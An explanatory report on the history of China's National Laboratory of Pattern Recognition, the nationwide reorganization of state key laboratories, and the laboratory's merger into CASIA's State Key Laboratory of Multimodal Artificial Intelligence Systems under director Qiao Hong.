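# The reorganization of China's National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition into the State Key Laboratory of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Systems

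## What was the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition?

The National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition (NLPR) was a state-funded research laboratory in Beijing. It opened in 1987 as part of the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) and worked on methods for interpreting images, speech and text by computer. In the early 2020s China reorganized its state key laboratories, and CASIA combined NLPR with another of its laboratories to form the State Key Laboratory of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Systems (MAIS). Most public information about NLPR comes from its directors or its host institute, and little of it has been independently checked.

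### Pattern recognition and related terms

Liu Cheng-Lin, then NLPR's director, defined pattern recognition in an interview with the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* as processing and analysing data that represent objects or phenomena in order to describe, classify and explain them (Zhu, 2016, *刘成林：从模式识别到类脑研究*). The data are mostly perceptual, such as images, video and speech. Examples include software that reads handwritten addresses or compares a face with a passport photograph. Liu also described an older sense of the term, the ability of living things to recognize what is around them, which psychologists and cognitive scientists study. NLPR worked mainly on the computing side but repeatedly returned to questions about the brain.

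Liu treated pattern recognition as a branch of artificial intelligence. In this scheme, AI covers perception, thinking, action and learning, and pattern recognition deals mainly with perception, especially sight and hearing. According to Liu, the two fields separated in the 1960s and have shown signs of merging again since 2000.

Two newer terms, "multimodal system" and "foundation model", matter for what became of the laboratory. A multimodal system handles several kinds of data together, such as text, images, sound and sensor signals, whereas a simple image classifier receives only pictures. One example is a program that takes a photograph and a spoken question about it and answers in writing. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, instead of training a separate model for each, as they once did. A foundation model isn't necessarily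 multimodal, since some handle only text, and a multimodal system can be small and built for a single job.

### A state key laboratory inside CASIA

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is a state body that runs research institutes across the country, including the Institute of Automation (CASIA). According to an institute profile on the recruitment site Zhaopin, CASIA dates from October 1956. The whole institute moved into the space programme in 1968, and the academy rebuilt it in 1970. Its early work was in control science, the study of how to steer machines and processes. *CASIA Celebrates 45th Anniversary* (edu.cn, 2001) reported that the institute's president, Tan Tieniu, credited it with contributions to China's nuclear weapons and first satellites. Pattern recognition came later, in the reform period that began in the late 1970s. By the end of 2014 the institute had 574 staff in post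 and 11 research departments, among them NLPR and the State Key Laboratory of Management and Control for Complex Systems. In its published accounts for 2023 (*中国科学院自动化研究所2023年度部门决算*), CASIA describes its main field as intelligent science and technology.

A state key laboratory is a laboratory inside a university, institute or company that holds a central government designation, which brings funding, equipment and standing. Weinstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *China's State Key Laboratory System*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that most of these laboratories began as existing research units that the government then promoted. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes them in *Controlling the innovation chain* (2023) as small and focused on one discipline, generally with tens to hundreds of staff. The designation is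 selective, but 254 laboratories held it at the end of 2016, according to the *2016 Annual Report on State Key Laboratories* (2017) from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Of these, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) ran 78, and 32 worked in information science.

NLPR was among the oldest of China's state key laboratories. Its fullest history is *模式识别国家重点实验室* (2016), a short article that its host institute, CASIA, published in the academy's bulletin under the laboratory's Chinese name. Planning began in 1984 with money from the State Planning Commission, as part of the first group of state key laboratories, and NLPR opened to outside researchers in August 1987. According to Weinstein and colleagues, the programme's first wave comprised 81 laboratories, for which the Chinese state paid about $140 million and the World Bank about $86 million.

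Evaluators rated NLPR "excellent" in 1990 and 2007. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, began assessing state key laboratories in 1990, so the earlier rating probably came from the first round. CASIA's article mentions no other "excellent" ratings, and an institute would be unlikely to omit one when describing its own laboratory. This suggests that NLPR scored lower in any other round before 2016, though no published score confirms it.

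### Three research lines

CASIA's article lists three main research directions for the laboratory: the basic theory of pattern recognition, image processing and computer vision, and speech and language processing.

Theory here means the questions common to all recognition systems, whatever their data: how a program should turn a picture or a sound into numbers, and how it should use examples to learn which numbers belong to which category. Liu's earlier description, *China's National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition*, written for the newsletter of the International Association for Pattern Recognition with figures from June 2007, shows that the group responsible for these questions also studied brain scans. Liu reasoned that recognition methods could detect signs of cognitive disorders in the scans early, and that findings about the brain could suggest better recognition methods. The most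 concrete result in this area is an atlas that divides the human brain into 246 subregions, which an NLPR team completed with Chinese and foreign partners after six years of work. CASIA does not list the atlas under any of the three directions; this report includes it under theory because of how the laboratory grouped its work in 2007.

*Current Machine Vision Research at the NLPR* (Tan, 2002) listed the reconstruction of three-dimensional scenes among the laboratory's major computer vision projects. Liu (2007) also listed motion detection, camera calibration, sports video search and a system for analysing traffic accidents.

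The best-documented product is iris recognition, which identifies a person by the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil. NLPR's Smart Iris Recognition group, under Tan and Sun Zhenan, worked on every step, from building trial cameras and controlling how they captured the eye to cleaning up the image, encoding the iris texture as a set of features, and matching that code against stored ones. A spin-off company, Zhongke Hongba, took the technology to market. CASIA reports large-scale use in mines, banks, policing and the courts, as well as the first Chinese smartphone to support iris recognition.

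The speech and language group worked on speech recognition, machine translation and sentence parsing. It also led the Chinese Linguistic Data Consortium, which shares Chinese text and speech data with other researchers. The group's documented commercial success is speech synthesis, which converts text into speech. CASIA says Baidu, Tencent, Lenovo, 360 and Sogou used the laboratory's technology widely in their products. It gives no sales or user numbers for the synthesized voices or the iris systems, so the institute's own statement is the only evidence of how widely they were used.

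NLPR was already using the word "multimodal", which appears in its successor's name, by 2007. Its speech group studied multimodal interaction between people and computers. Its biometrics centre, formed in 2003, worked on combining traits such as face, iris, fingerprint, palmprint, gait and handwriting, and released a public database of several traits. According to CASIA, more than 10,000 research institutions in 120 countries were using the laboratory's multimodal biometric data by 2016. The word has a narrower sense in biometrics than in its current use, because most of these traits are captured as images and the purpose is always to establish a person's identity.

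### Size, output and leadership

NLPR had a small permanent staff. In June 2007 it had 35 staff members, 30 of them researchers. Weinstein and colleagues, using later figures, found an average of 66 full-time staff across 92 government-run state key laboratories. NLPR also had 130 doctoral students, 92 master's students, 10 postdoctoral fellows and about 40 visiting scholars. About 90 percent of its funding in 2007 came from government-sponsored projects and the rest from industry.

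The 2016 article gives no headcount. It lists honours instead: one member of the academy, four fellows of the engineering association IEEE, four fellows of the International Association for Pattern Recognition, and seven winners of the national fund for distinguished young scholars. It also reports the following output:

| Measure | CASIA's figure, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Papers a year | more than 200 |
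| Chinese invention patents granted | more than 100 |
| Research projects under way | more than 200 |
| Research projects since founding | more than 1,000 |
| National science and technology prizes | 6, all second class |

According to CASIA, the papers appeared mostly in leading international journals and conferences, including the main venues for computer vision and computational linguistics. Counts like these show that the laboratory was academically productive, but they are weak evidence of the quality of its work. The prizes are better evidence of quality because outsiders award them.

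NLPR's founding director was Ma Songde. Tan Tieniu returned from the University of Reading in January 1998 and directed the laboratory until 2013, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *TAN Tieniu* (2013). The term ended in December of that year, according to a CV on the website of the CAS Institute of Automation (CASIA). Tan also ran CASIA for much of that time. By 2016, Liu, who had been deputy director in 2007, was director and Tan chaired the academic committee.

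ShanghaiTech University's profile *Chenglin Liu* lists Liu as director of NLPR and a vice president of CASIA. Liu probably remained director until the reorganization, but this is an inference because the profile is undated.

### The brain-inspired centre of 2015

In 2015 CASIA set up a research centre for brain-inspired intelligence, with NLPR as its main body. That year CASIA and the academy's neuroscience institute in Shanghai also began jointly leading a new CAS Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology. Liu described brain-inspired intelligence to Zhu as machine intelligence whose designers borrow from how the brain processes information and how people learn and behave.

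The motive was dissatisfaction with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which by then dominated the field. Liu named three weaknesses: deep learning needed large numbers of hand-labelled examples, the resulting systems adapted poorly when conditions changed, and they usually classified things without explaining their structure. People, by contrast, start from a few examples and keep adjusting. Liu was also concerned about energy use, putting the human brain at about 20 watts and a server with graphics processors at 2,000 or more, and hoped that new chips would narrow the gap.

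CASIA presented all this as a change of direction for the whole institute. Its Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab describes the effort as a long-term strategic programme and the latest stage in a move from automation to information technology and then to "Intelligence Science". CAS was moving in the same direction, adding brain-inspired intelligence to an existing research programme that mapped the brain's connections, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2016) describe in the academy's bulletin.

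In January 2025 the science ministry approved a separate laboratory with "brain" in its name, the State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology. In 2016 an observer might well have expected any successor to NLPR to have that word in its name. According to Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026), the academy's brain-science centre hosts the laboratory, which was built on an older neuroscience laboratory with contributions from CASIA and others.

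### Why the English name misleads

In Chinese, NLPR was a *guojia zhongdian shiyanshi*, or state key laboratory. *Guojia* can mean either "state" or "national", and *zhongdian* means "key". The English name uses "national" and omits "key", which makes it match the title of a different and higher class of institution, the national laboratory (*guojia shiyanshi*). MERICS (2023) places national laboratories at the top of the Chinese system, above the various kinds of key laboratory.

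NLPR never belonged to that class. It is not among the seven pilot national laboratories named in the science ministry's report for 2016, or the 20 national laboratories and research centres that Weinstein and colleagues list. The nearest to it in subject was a planned national laboratory for information science at Tsinghua University. In 2016 the ministry reported a special fund of 4.17 billion yuan for state key laboratories, or roughly 16 million yuan each on average, while the pilot national laboratory for marine science in Qingdao received 200 million yuan.

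NLPR's directors described its status inconsistently. In 2002 Tan called it one of China's first "national research laboratories". Liu's 2007 article uses almost the same sentence, but with the correct term, "state key laboratories". The English name remained in use after the reorganization. NLPR's web page *Zhenan Sun* gives the affiliation of Sun, one of the two leaders of the iris group, as "NLPR, MAIS, CASIA".

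## Why and how did China reorganize its state key laboratories?

NLPR's English name did not follow the pattern in the science ministry's 2008 rules, *国家重点实验室建设与运行管理办法* (Measures for Building and Running State Key Laboratories), under which a state key laboratory's English name should begin "State Key Laboratory of". The rules also set out how a laboratory could gain or lose the designation. China's government began revising this system in 2017 and announced a full reorganization in 2021. It wanted the laboratories to overlap less and to work on national problems, above all dependence on foreign technology. Previously, their main job had been to build up academic disciplines.

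### The system before the reform

Under the old rules, a laboratory could apply to become a state key laboratory only if a ministry or local government already recognized it as a key laboratory and it had been running and open to outsiders for at least two years. The science ministry published a guide to the fields it wanted, supervising bodies put candidates forward, and experts chose among them. NLPR's supervising body was the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A successful laboratory had up to two years to build itself up before a final inspection. Later changes of name, research direction or structure needed the ministry's approval, so laboratories could already merge under these rules.

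Under the 2008 funding rules, *国家重点实验室专项经费管理办法*, a special central fund paid for running costs, visiting researchers, the laboratory's own research projects and new equipment every five years. It did not pay regular staff salaries, and the host institution could not take a share for overheads. Laboratories inside companies received nothing from it. The science ministry sorted laboratories into tiers by their review results, field and size, and the finance ministry set the annual amount for each tier.

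The laboratories received less from the special fund than from research projects. China's Ministry of Science and Technology reported that in 2016, state key laboratories and pilot national laboratories received 21.37 billion yuan for research projects, more than four times what they received from the special funds. The designation also helped laboratories get project funding, because the 2008 rules called for national research programmes to give them priority.

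Each laboratory faced a review every five years. The ministry's 2014 review rules, *国家重点实验室评估规则*, based half the score on research, 30 percent on staff and training, and 20 percent on openness and management. Experts scored every laboratory in a field, then visited roughly the top 30 percent and the bottom 20 percent. A laboratory that failed lost its designation, while one graded just above failing had two years to correct its faults. Few failed; in the ministry's 2016 review of 75 biology and medicine laboratories, one failed and eight had to improve.

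MERICS ranks state key laboratories directly below the national laboratories and level with the national engineering research centres, which develop technology for industry. Candidates for promotion to state key laboratory status came from the lower-ranked key laboratories run by ministries and provinces.

### Why the counts differ

Companies ran many state key laboratories, and some counts leave these out. *state labs to curb duplication and improve links with enterprise* (2018), a briefing by the research firm China Policy, lists 177 company laboratories in 2016 and another 21 that provinces and the central government ran together. *新型举国体制下对国家重点实验室重组的战略思考* (2022), an article on the reorganization by Sun Ninghui, a computer scientist at the academy's Institute of Computing Technology, gives a later official total.

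| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 254 | University and institute laboratories, end of 2016 | China's Ministry of Science and Technology |
| 469 | An incomplete dataset from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with 184 company laboratories | Weinstein and colleagues |
| 503 | Official total, end of 2017 | China Policy |
| 522 | Official total, end of 2020 | Sun |
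| 533 | Official statistics, including laboratories that had lost the designation | MERICS |

The difference between 469 and 533 does not show whether the number of laboratories grew, because CSET's researchers missed some laboratories and MERICS counted some that no longer held the title.

### From expansion to reorganization, 2017–2022

In August 2017 the science ministry, the finance ministry and the national planning commission issued *国家科技创新基地优化整合方案*, a plan to consolidate the country's research bases. The three agencies cited duplication between bases and unclear roles as problems, and called for a system that laboratories could leave as well as join.

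The government still expected the number of laboratories to grow. In June 2018 the science and finance ministries issued their "Opinions on Strengthening the Construction and Development of State Key Laboratories". According to China Daily's *China to have 700 national key labs by 2020*, the ministries wanted about 700 laboratories by 2020 and a finished system by 2025, and warned that laggards would "face readjustment". The newspaper said this would more than triple the total from 220, but that figure probably left out the company laboratories. From the official total of 503, the planned increase was about 40 percent.

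The 2018 document also emphasized basic science more than the later reform did. Its priorities included mathematics, physics, chemistry, stem cells and brain science. Directors of the academy's laboratories expected more autonomy and less emphasis on counting papers, according to China Policy.

China planned to have 700 state key laboratories by the end of 2020 but had only 522, a net gain of 19 in three years. *China accelerates plan to build 700 state-backed labs* (Feng, 2020) reported that there were 501 at the end of 2018 and that China was pushing to reach the target within the year. MERICS attributes the slowdown in approvals to official concern about inefficiency and quality.

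In January 2021 the science ministry announced a "systemic restructuring" of the laboratories at its annual work conference, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US tech rivalry*. By then American sanctions had cut the telecommunications company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC off from some US technology. In March the government included the reorganization in its 14th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2021 to 2025. The plan's official text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和 2035 年远景目标纲要*, devotes its fourth chapter to strengthening "national strategic" scientific forces. That December the science minister wrote an essay about the reorganization, *坚持“四个面向”，重组国家重点实验室体系*.

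Officials said in January 2022 that the reorganization plans were complete, according to Weinstein and colleagues, who treated the statement with some caution. The first approvals came the same year. One was for a laboratory for processor chips at the Institute of Computing Technology, according to Sun, who then directed an older state key laboratory for computer architecture there. The new laboratory probably grew out of the old one, although Sun does not say so directly. If it did, the change of name fits the purpose of the reform, because it replaces an academic discipline with a product that China had trouble buying.

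### What a laboratory had to show

Laboratories did not automatically keep their old designation. According to MERICS, they were called on to justify continued central support by showing that their work served national needs, solved problems in "key and core technologies", and had high international standing. "Key and core technologies" is official shorthand for technologies that China needs and other countries can withhold. Laboratory heads responded by holding conferences to explain the future direction of their research.

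The laboratories that passed moved into a new system under a new title. Others lost central support, and some merged, including the two older laboratories at CASIA. The government also founded new ones. No published scores show how officials weighed the three grounds, so it is hard to tell whether a laboratory with excellent papers but little strategic use could have survived.

The title changed only slightly in Chinese and hardly at all in English. The new title, *quanguo zhongdian shiyanshi*, replaces *guojia* with *quanguo* ("nationwide"). MERICS translates it as "National Key Laboratories" and warns readers not to confuse these with national laboratories. However, China Daily had already used "national key laboratories" for the old ones in 2018, and many laboratories with the new title still call themselves "State Key Laboratory" in English. Chinese usage is also inconsistent. In a January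 article, Science and Technology Daily (2026) lists three laboratories by their new titles but introduces them as a group under the old one.

### Sun Ninghui's case for the reform

Sun acknowledges that the old laboratories had done well. They took part in 67.1 percent of the projects that won the national natural science prize between 2016 and 2019, and in 57.4 percent of those that won the prize for scientific and technological progress. But Sun argues that they are no longer needed for their original job of developing disciplines, because leading universities and the academy's institutes can now do this on their own. Sun also argues that everyone claims to be helping with urgent national problems, but nobody is responsible for solving them.

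Sun traces this to how China has funded science. In the early decades of the People's Republic, the state assigned research by command, which produced nuclear weapons and a satellite but left science cut off from the economy. From 1986, a high-technology programme called 863 gave individual team leaders autonomy and had them compete for funding. Sun credits that system with high-performance computers and the BeiDou navigation satellites. It also left the country with many small teams that struggled to combine for large tasks. From 2011 to 2015, dozens of government departments ran nearly a hundred national research programmes.

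In this account, the laboratories had the same weakness. Most were small, some were patched together from several university departments, and some were just an existing department with a second name. Data from Weinstein and colleagues support the point about size. The government-run laboratories in their sample had between 23 and 205 full-time staff.

Sun wants each new laboratory to take responsibility for a defined problem and to treat scientific questions as a means of solving it. The old laboratories were organized around disciplines, which have no end date, so they could last as long as their reviews were good. A new laboratory should solve its problem within 10 to 15 years, after which the government might close it or give it a different problem, even if it had performed well. Sun models this change on the Chinese army's move from regional commands to brigades that combine tanks, artillery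 and other units and can fight independently. The priority fields include artificial intelligence, integrated circuits, carbon reduction, and crop and livestock breeding.

The 2014 review rules already gave the old laboratories credit for meeting major national needs, so Sun's claim that reviewers judged them mainly by papers and international academic influence is too strong as a description of the rules. It may be closer to what happened in practice. MERICS describes a robotics laboratory in Shenyang that received a "good" rating in 2012 and concluded that it needed more papers in indexed journals to get a better one. The laboratory published 149 papers in 2017 and received an "excellent" rating that year.

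The argument for the remedy is weaker. Sun gives no evidence that larger laboratories, or laboratories with a deadline, solve problems faster. The foreign examples, such as SEMATECH in the United States, are research consortia that companies formed to develop chips. They are better evidence for working more closely with industry, which Sun also recommends, than for reorganizing laboratories in universities and institutes.

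Sun is more cautious than the military language suggests, and thinks that basic research should stay outside the new system and that the government should not make every laboratory follow the same model. In Sun's view, the hardest task is turning a strategic need into a real scientific question. For example, chip designers often speak of an "energy wall", but Sun considers this only a symptom or an industrial need, and researchers still have to find the scientific problem behind it.

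### The MERICS critique

In a 2023 study, MERICS accepts much of this diagnosis, agreeing that China had too many scattered programmes, laboratories and development zones, and that these had weakened the central government's ability to steer. But it is more worried about the steering itself. It says Beijing is reversing decades of local experimentation and growing autonomy for researchers, while the Communist Party defines the goals of science in ever narrower national terms. MERICS expects this to strain relations with foreign scientists and make collaboration with Europe "more political, limited, and transactional".

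Most of the evidence for this comes from policy documents and speeches by China's leader, Xi Jinping, which show what the government intended. MERICS published the study in February 2023, when the first new laboratories were at most about a year old, so its claims about the effect on research were forecasts.

Parts of Sun's article can be read as a reply to MERICS, although it appeared two months earlier. Sun points out that universities, research institutes and the National Natural Science Foundation still support research driven by curiosity. The new system is also meant to keep competition, with institutions bidding to solve problems the state chooses. Weinstein and colleagues think Chinese leaders drew partly on an OECD model of how ideas move between companies, universities and government, and they compare the teaming of researchers with developers to Bell Labs, the American telephone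 company's research arm. Like MERICS, they see reducing dependence on foreign technology as a central aim.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the centre can choose the right problems. Sun's own account gives some reason to doubt that it can. Sun writes that each priority field should have a group of leading scientists to plan its work, but that in 2022 China had no mechanism for creating such groups.

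### Hong Kong and the state of the reform by 2026

Hong Kong's universities also hosted state key laboratories before the reform, such as one for synthetic chemistry at the University of Hong Kong. In August 2025 the science minister, Yin Hejun, unveiled plaques there for 15 laboratories, according to *15 national key laboratories unveiled in Hong Kong* (Wang and Meng, 2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Unlike Sun, Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, described the purpose as making the city an international technology hub and bringing its laboratories into national research programmes. The report does not mention supply cut-offs or any laboratories that merged or closed.

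On the mainland, the reform did more than shrink the system. A 2024 report from the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission says that the number of reorganized and newly founded laboratories in the city had grown and that more companies were taking part as joint founders. Of the laboratories led by Shanghai institutions, 82 percent worked in fields tied to the city's three leading industries or other priority industries.

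MERICS had expected the process to run until 2025, which seems to have been roughly right. In November of that year, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Laboratories* (2025) described a reorganization under way since 2021 as "now largely complete". That statement covers only the academy's own key laboratories, a separate category that overlaps with the national one. No equivalent announcement for the whole country is publicly known, nor is the total number of laboratories with the new designation.

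Such figures used to be easier to find. The science ministry's Department of Basic Research helped compile the ministry's report for 2016, which gave contact details for every university and institute laboratory. In January 2025 the ministry renamed the department "Department I", which MERICS's *Greater secrecy in science and tech makes China's progress harder to decipher* (2025) treats as a sign of growing secrecy in Chinese science policy. Anyone tracing what happened to a particular laboratory now depends largely on what its host institution publishes.

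## What was combined to form the new laboratory, and who leads it?

The roboticist Qiao Hong directs MAIS and gave the fullest public account of it at a forum of the 2023 World Water Congress. In the slides, *人工智能技术应用与社会创新机制* (2023), or "AI applications and mechanisms for social innovation", Qiao states that CASIA created MAIS by merging two long-established state key laboratories. These were almost certainly NLPR and the State Key Laboratory of Management and Control for Complex Systems (the complex-systems laboratory).

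### The two older laboratories

Qiao does not name the two laboratories, but she claims that MAIS's researchers were the first in China to study pattern recognition and complex systems, the subjects of CASIA's two state key laboratories before the reform. She came to MAIS from the complex-systems laboratory, where she was deputy director.

Staff affiliations are further evidence. Yan Huang, a computer vision researcher with an NLPR email address, has a CV that lists a job at MAIS starting in October 2019, before MAIS existed. Huang probably stayed in the same post while the laboratory changed. The International Federation of Automatic Control's page *Long Cheng* lists Cheng, a control researcher, as an adjunct professor at MAIS.

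The complex-systems laboratory's founding director was Fei-Yue Wang, who has worked at CASIA since 1999. A complex system has many interacting parts, so nobody can predict its behaviour by studying one part alone. In city traffic, for example, each driver reacts to other drivers as well as to the signals. Wang is best known for "parallel" management and control, in which engineers build a computer model of such a system and run it alongside the real one. Before a large football match, traffic managers could try several signal timings in the model and use the best one on the streets. They would then compare the actual traffic with the model's forecast and correct the model.

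NLPR's programs mostly produced descriptions of data, such as a name for a face or a transcript of a spoken sentence, while control research produces actions. But the two laboratories' research also overlapped. Qiao's CV at the University of Science and Technology of China lists papers from her years as deputy director on grouping images, following a person from one video camera to another, and detecting pedestrians with several kinds of camera. NLPR's vision researchers could have written any of these. The reform aimed to reduce such duplication, though no public document gives this as the reason for the merger.

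### The date of the merger

Qiao's slides don't include an approval date. On 30 May 2023 CASIA posted a guide for outside researchers who wanted MAIS to fund their projects that year, so the science ministry had approved the laboratory by then. Approval probably came some time earlier, since MAIS needed a budget and a list of topics before it could invite applications. A second guide followed in April 2024.

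The earliest possible date is less certain. Qiao's CV, last edited on 24 October 2022, still lists the deputy directorship of the complex-systems laboratory as a current post. That suggests the merger had not yet taken effect, but universities often leave such pages out of date. The ministry could also have approved MAIS before CASIA changed anyone's job title.

MAIS was most likely approved in 2022 or early 2023. Qiao places it in the first batch of approvals. The Institute of Computing Technology's chip laboratory was approved in 2022, and Tsinghua University dates its new-style laboratory for internet architecture to the same year. Approvals continued for some time, however, and Tsinghua's laboratory for space-based networks dates from 2024.

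### From scientific principles to platforms

Qiao describes MAIS's mission in two parts. One is a complete "innovation chain" that runs from scientific principles through theory, technology and systems to platforms. The other is a closed loop of perception, cognition, decision and control. The theme of multimodal intelligent systems connects the two.

In *模式识别国家重点实验室*, the 2016 article on NLPR, CASIA said that the laboratory studied how people recognize patterns and looked for effective ways to do the same by computer. NLPR was also meant to lead the discipline of pattern recognition and supply industry with knowledge, technology and trained people. MAIS's chain goes further, because the laboratory itself is meant to develop ideas into working systems.

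Qiao's own robotics research illustrates the links of the chain, which she does not explain. She started from the observation that people can do precise work although their individual muscles and senses are imprecise. From this she developed a theory of how a robot could do the same, and then methods for controlling its movements. The systems are robots with artificial muscles and skeletons and, more recently, humanoid robots. Her team's facility for designing and assembling humanoids would count as a platform.

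The slides also suggest why Qiao wants all this in one organization. She argues that the United States was first with ChatGPT, AlphaGo, AlphaFold and humanoid robots because its best scientists work closely with large, skilled engineering teams. Some of these examples were not American firsts. DeepMind, which built the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, is a London company owned by Google, and Japan's Waseda University built a full-size humanoid robot in the early 1970s. DeepMind's success does support her point about combining scientists and engineers, but because DeepMind is a company, it is weak evidence that merging two state laboratories would have the same effect.

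### How the loop works in a robot

Suppose that someone asks a robot to put a steel peg into the left-hand hole of a metal block. The four stages of the loop would work roughly as follows:

1. **Perception.** Speech software turns the request into text, and vision software finds the peg and the holes in the camera image.
2. **Cognition.** The robot works out which hole the speaker means, and that it must leave one end of the peg free.
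3. **Decision.** It chooses where to grip the peg, which path to follow and in what order to make the movements.
4. **Control.** It turns the path into commands for the motors and corrects the arm when it drifts.

The loop is closed because every movement changes what the robot sees and feels. If the peg slips in the gripper, the cameras record its new position and the robot has to plan again.

NLPR's research on images, speech and language mainly served the first two stages, while the complex-systems laboratory had more to offer in decision and control. The stages also depend on each other. For example, the camera and the arm use different coordinate systems, so a basic step called hand-eye calibration finds the rotation *R* and shift *t* that convert a point *p* in the camera's coordinates to *Rp* + *t* in the arm's. If either is wrong, the gripper misses the peg, even if the vision software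 has recognized it correctly. Qiao and colleagues published a calibration method in 2017.

Even good calibration may not be enough for a robot to push a peg straight into a hole if the hole is only 0.05 millimetres wider than the peg and the camera can be off by half a millimetre. Qiao's best-known idea, the "attractive region in environment", uses the shape of the objects to make up for the limits of the sensors, much as a bowl guides a marble to the bottom wherever someone drops it. The robot tilts the peg and presses its lower edge into the mouth of the hole. The rim blocks most sideways movement, so a steady push brings the peg to the same resting place from any starting point nearby. This fixes the peg's position more precisely than the camera could measure it, and the robot can then straighten the peg and push it in.

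At the water congress, Qiao applied the same loop to China's national water network. Satellites, drones and river gauges would monitor the network, and large multimodal models would combine the data to help managers forecast problems and test plans. Robots would inspect dams and canals, work underwater and collect samples. This is similar to the problems that the complex-systems laboratory studied, and the perception would draw on the kind of research NLPR did.

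Qiao also gave a strategic reason for the work. Citing a 2021 article in a Chinese water journal, she said that over 90 percent of the network's information and industrial control equipment was foreign, and over 80 percent was American. The reform was meant to reduce such dependence on foreign technology. The slides present the robots and models as proposals and report no water project that MAIS had completed.

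### Size and standing

Qiao says MAIS has more than 1,000 people, including three members of the academy and over 300 "high-end" scientific and technical staff. The total appears to include students, because she says doctoral students make up more than 45 percent of it. That would leave roughly 550 others, nearly as many people as all of CASIA employed at the end of 2014. Unless CASIA has grown a lot since then, MAIS includes a large part of the institute. It is also much larger than any of the old government-run laboratories that Weinstein and colleagues studied.

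Some of the honours that Qiao lists also appear in CASIA's 2016 article on NLPR:

| Honour or award | NLPR, 2016 | MAIS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the academy | 1 | 3 |
| IEEE fellows | 4 | 15 |
| Winners of the national fund for distinguished young scholars | 7 | 16 |
| Winners of the national fund for excellent young scholars | 2 | 14 |
| Chief scientists of projects in the "973" basic research programme | 2 | 5 |

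The merger probably explains part of the increase, but the two counts are seven years apart. In that time, NLPR's own researchers could have won new awards, and CASIA could have hired people who already held them. One person can also appear in several rows.

Qiao, the director of MAIS, calls it one of the first five state key laboratories that the government approved in artificial intelligence, and the country's only "benchmark" laboratory for research on AI and robotics. No published list of the five is known, so the first claim rests on her word. The second depends on what "benchmark" means, which she does not explain. Shenyang had a state key laboratory for robotics well before the reform, so MAIS was not the only one to work on robots. Qiao also had a reason to describe MAIS favourably, because she was presenting it to possible partners, and the talk ended with an offer to help with the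 water network.

### Research groups

Public sources show only part of MAIS's internal structure. Sun Zhenan works on iris recognition, Huang on computer vision and Cheng on control. Qiao's slides also describe a team of more than 100 "high-end" staff, with one member of the academy, five full researchers and 36 associate researchers. This is probably her own robotics team, since she gives its numbers separately from the laboratory's.

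CASIA has a research centre dedicated to the Zidong Taichu models, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026).

Qiao's slides and university profiles do not name MAIS's deputy directors or its academic committee, so it is hard to tell whether CASIA balanced a director from the complex-systems laboratory with deputies from NLPR. The slides also do not name the three members of the academy, but Qiao, elected in 2021, is presumably one of them.

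### Qiao Hong

Qiao trained as a mechanical engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, then moved to Britain, where she took a master's degree at Strathclyde and finished her studies at De Montfort University in 1995. She worked at De Montfort, the City University of Hong Kong and the University of Manchester before joining the Chinese Academy of Sciences in August 2004. She became deputy director of the complex-systems laboratory in 2018.

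Her CV divides her research into the robot's "hand" (handling objects), "eye" (vision) and "brain" (control methods inspired by biology). She won a second-class National Natural Science Award in 2014, which the CV describes as one of only three such awards in robotics. According to Shenzhen University's *Hong Qiao*, foreign journals have called the attractive-region method "Qiao's concept", and researchers in the United States and Canada have applied it. The profile also credits her team with setting up an industrial robotics base in Guangdong province, which develops robots for precise assembly and fast sorting.

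The team led by Qiao, MAIS's director, also built the "Q Family", a group of humanoid robots that it first showed to the public in Beijing. China Daily reported that the team had set up a "big factory" to design and assemble such robots, and that several prototypes had passed "preliminary technical verification". The newspaper gave no figures for how fast the robots walked, how much they could lift or how often they failed, so readers can't judge their performance from the report.

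These robots are a practical test of the merger, because a humanoid must combine sight, language, planning and movement. But they also extend work Qiao was doing before MAIS existed, so her team might well have built them without the merger.

Qiao was director by 2023, according to China Daily and Shenzhen University. The university's profile is undated, but it lists her as a member of the 14th national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body whose current term began in March 2023. She is probably still director, as there is no public sign of a successor.

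### The brain laboratory of 2025

CASIA also contributed, with the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, to the State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology, which was approved in January 2025. Its researchers study how the brain forms concepts, reasons and makes flexible decisions. They also develop ways to record and alter brain activity, brain-computer interfaces, and brain-inspired AI systems.

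The Shenzhen institutes do not specify which CASIA groups took part. The most likely candidate is CASIA's Brain Atlas and Brain-inspired Intelligence Laboratory, which held its annual academic meeting in the month of the approval. CASIA's research news from early 2025 fits the new laboratory's programme well. It includes a study of how a monkey's brain guides its hand, an atlas of connections in the chimpanzee brain, and a wearable device that stimulates the brain with magnetic pulses.

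If this is right, not all of NLPR's research went to MAIS. Some of its work on brain scans, the brain atlas and brain-inspired intelligence may now belong to the brain laboratory. The split is probably not complete, since Qiao, who had worked on brain-inspired robots for years, listed them among the frontiers of AI in 2023.

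## How is the laboratory connected to CASIA's foundation models?

CASIA's best-known foundation models are called Zidong Taichu. The institute began work on them around 2020 and released the first in 2021, before MAIS existed. MAIS is also based at CASIA and works on multimodal AI, and it probably shares some staff with the Zidong Taichu project, but there is no known public record of MAIS having a role in building the models.

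### The models came first

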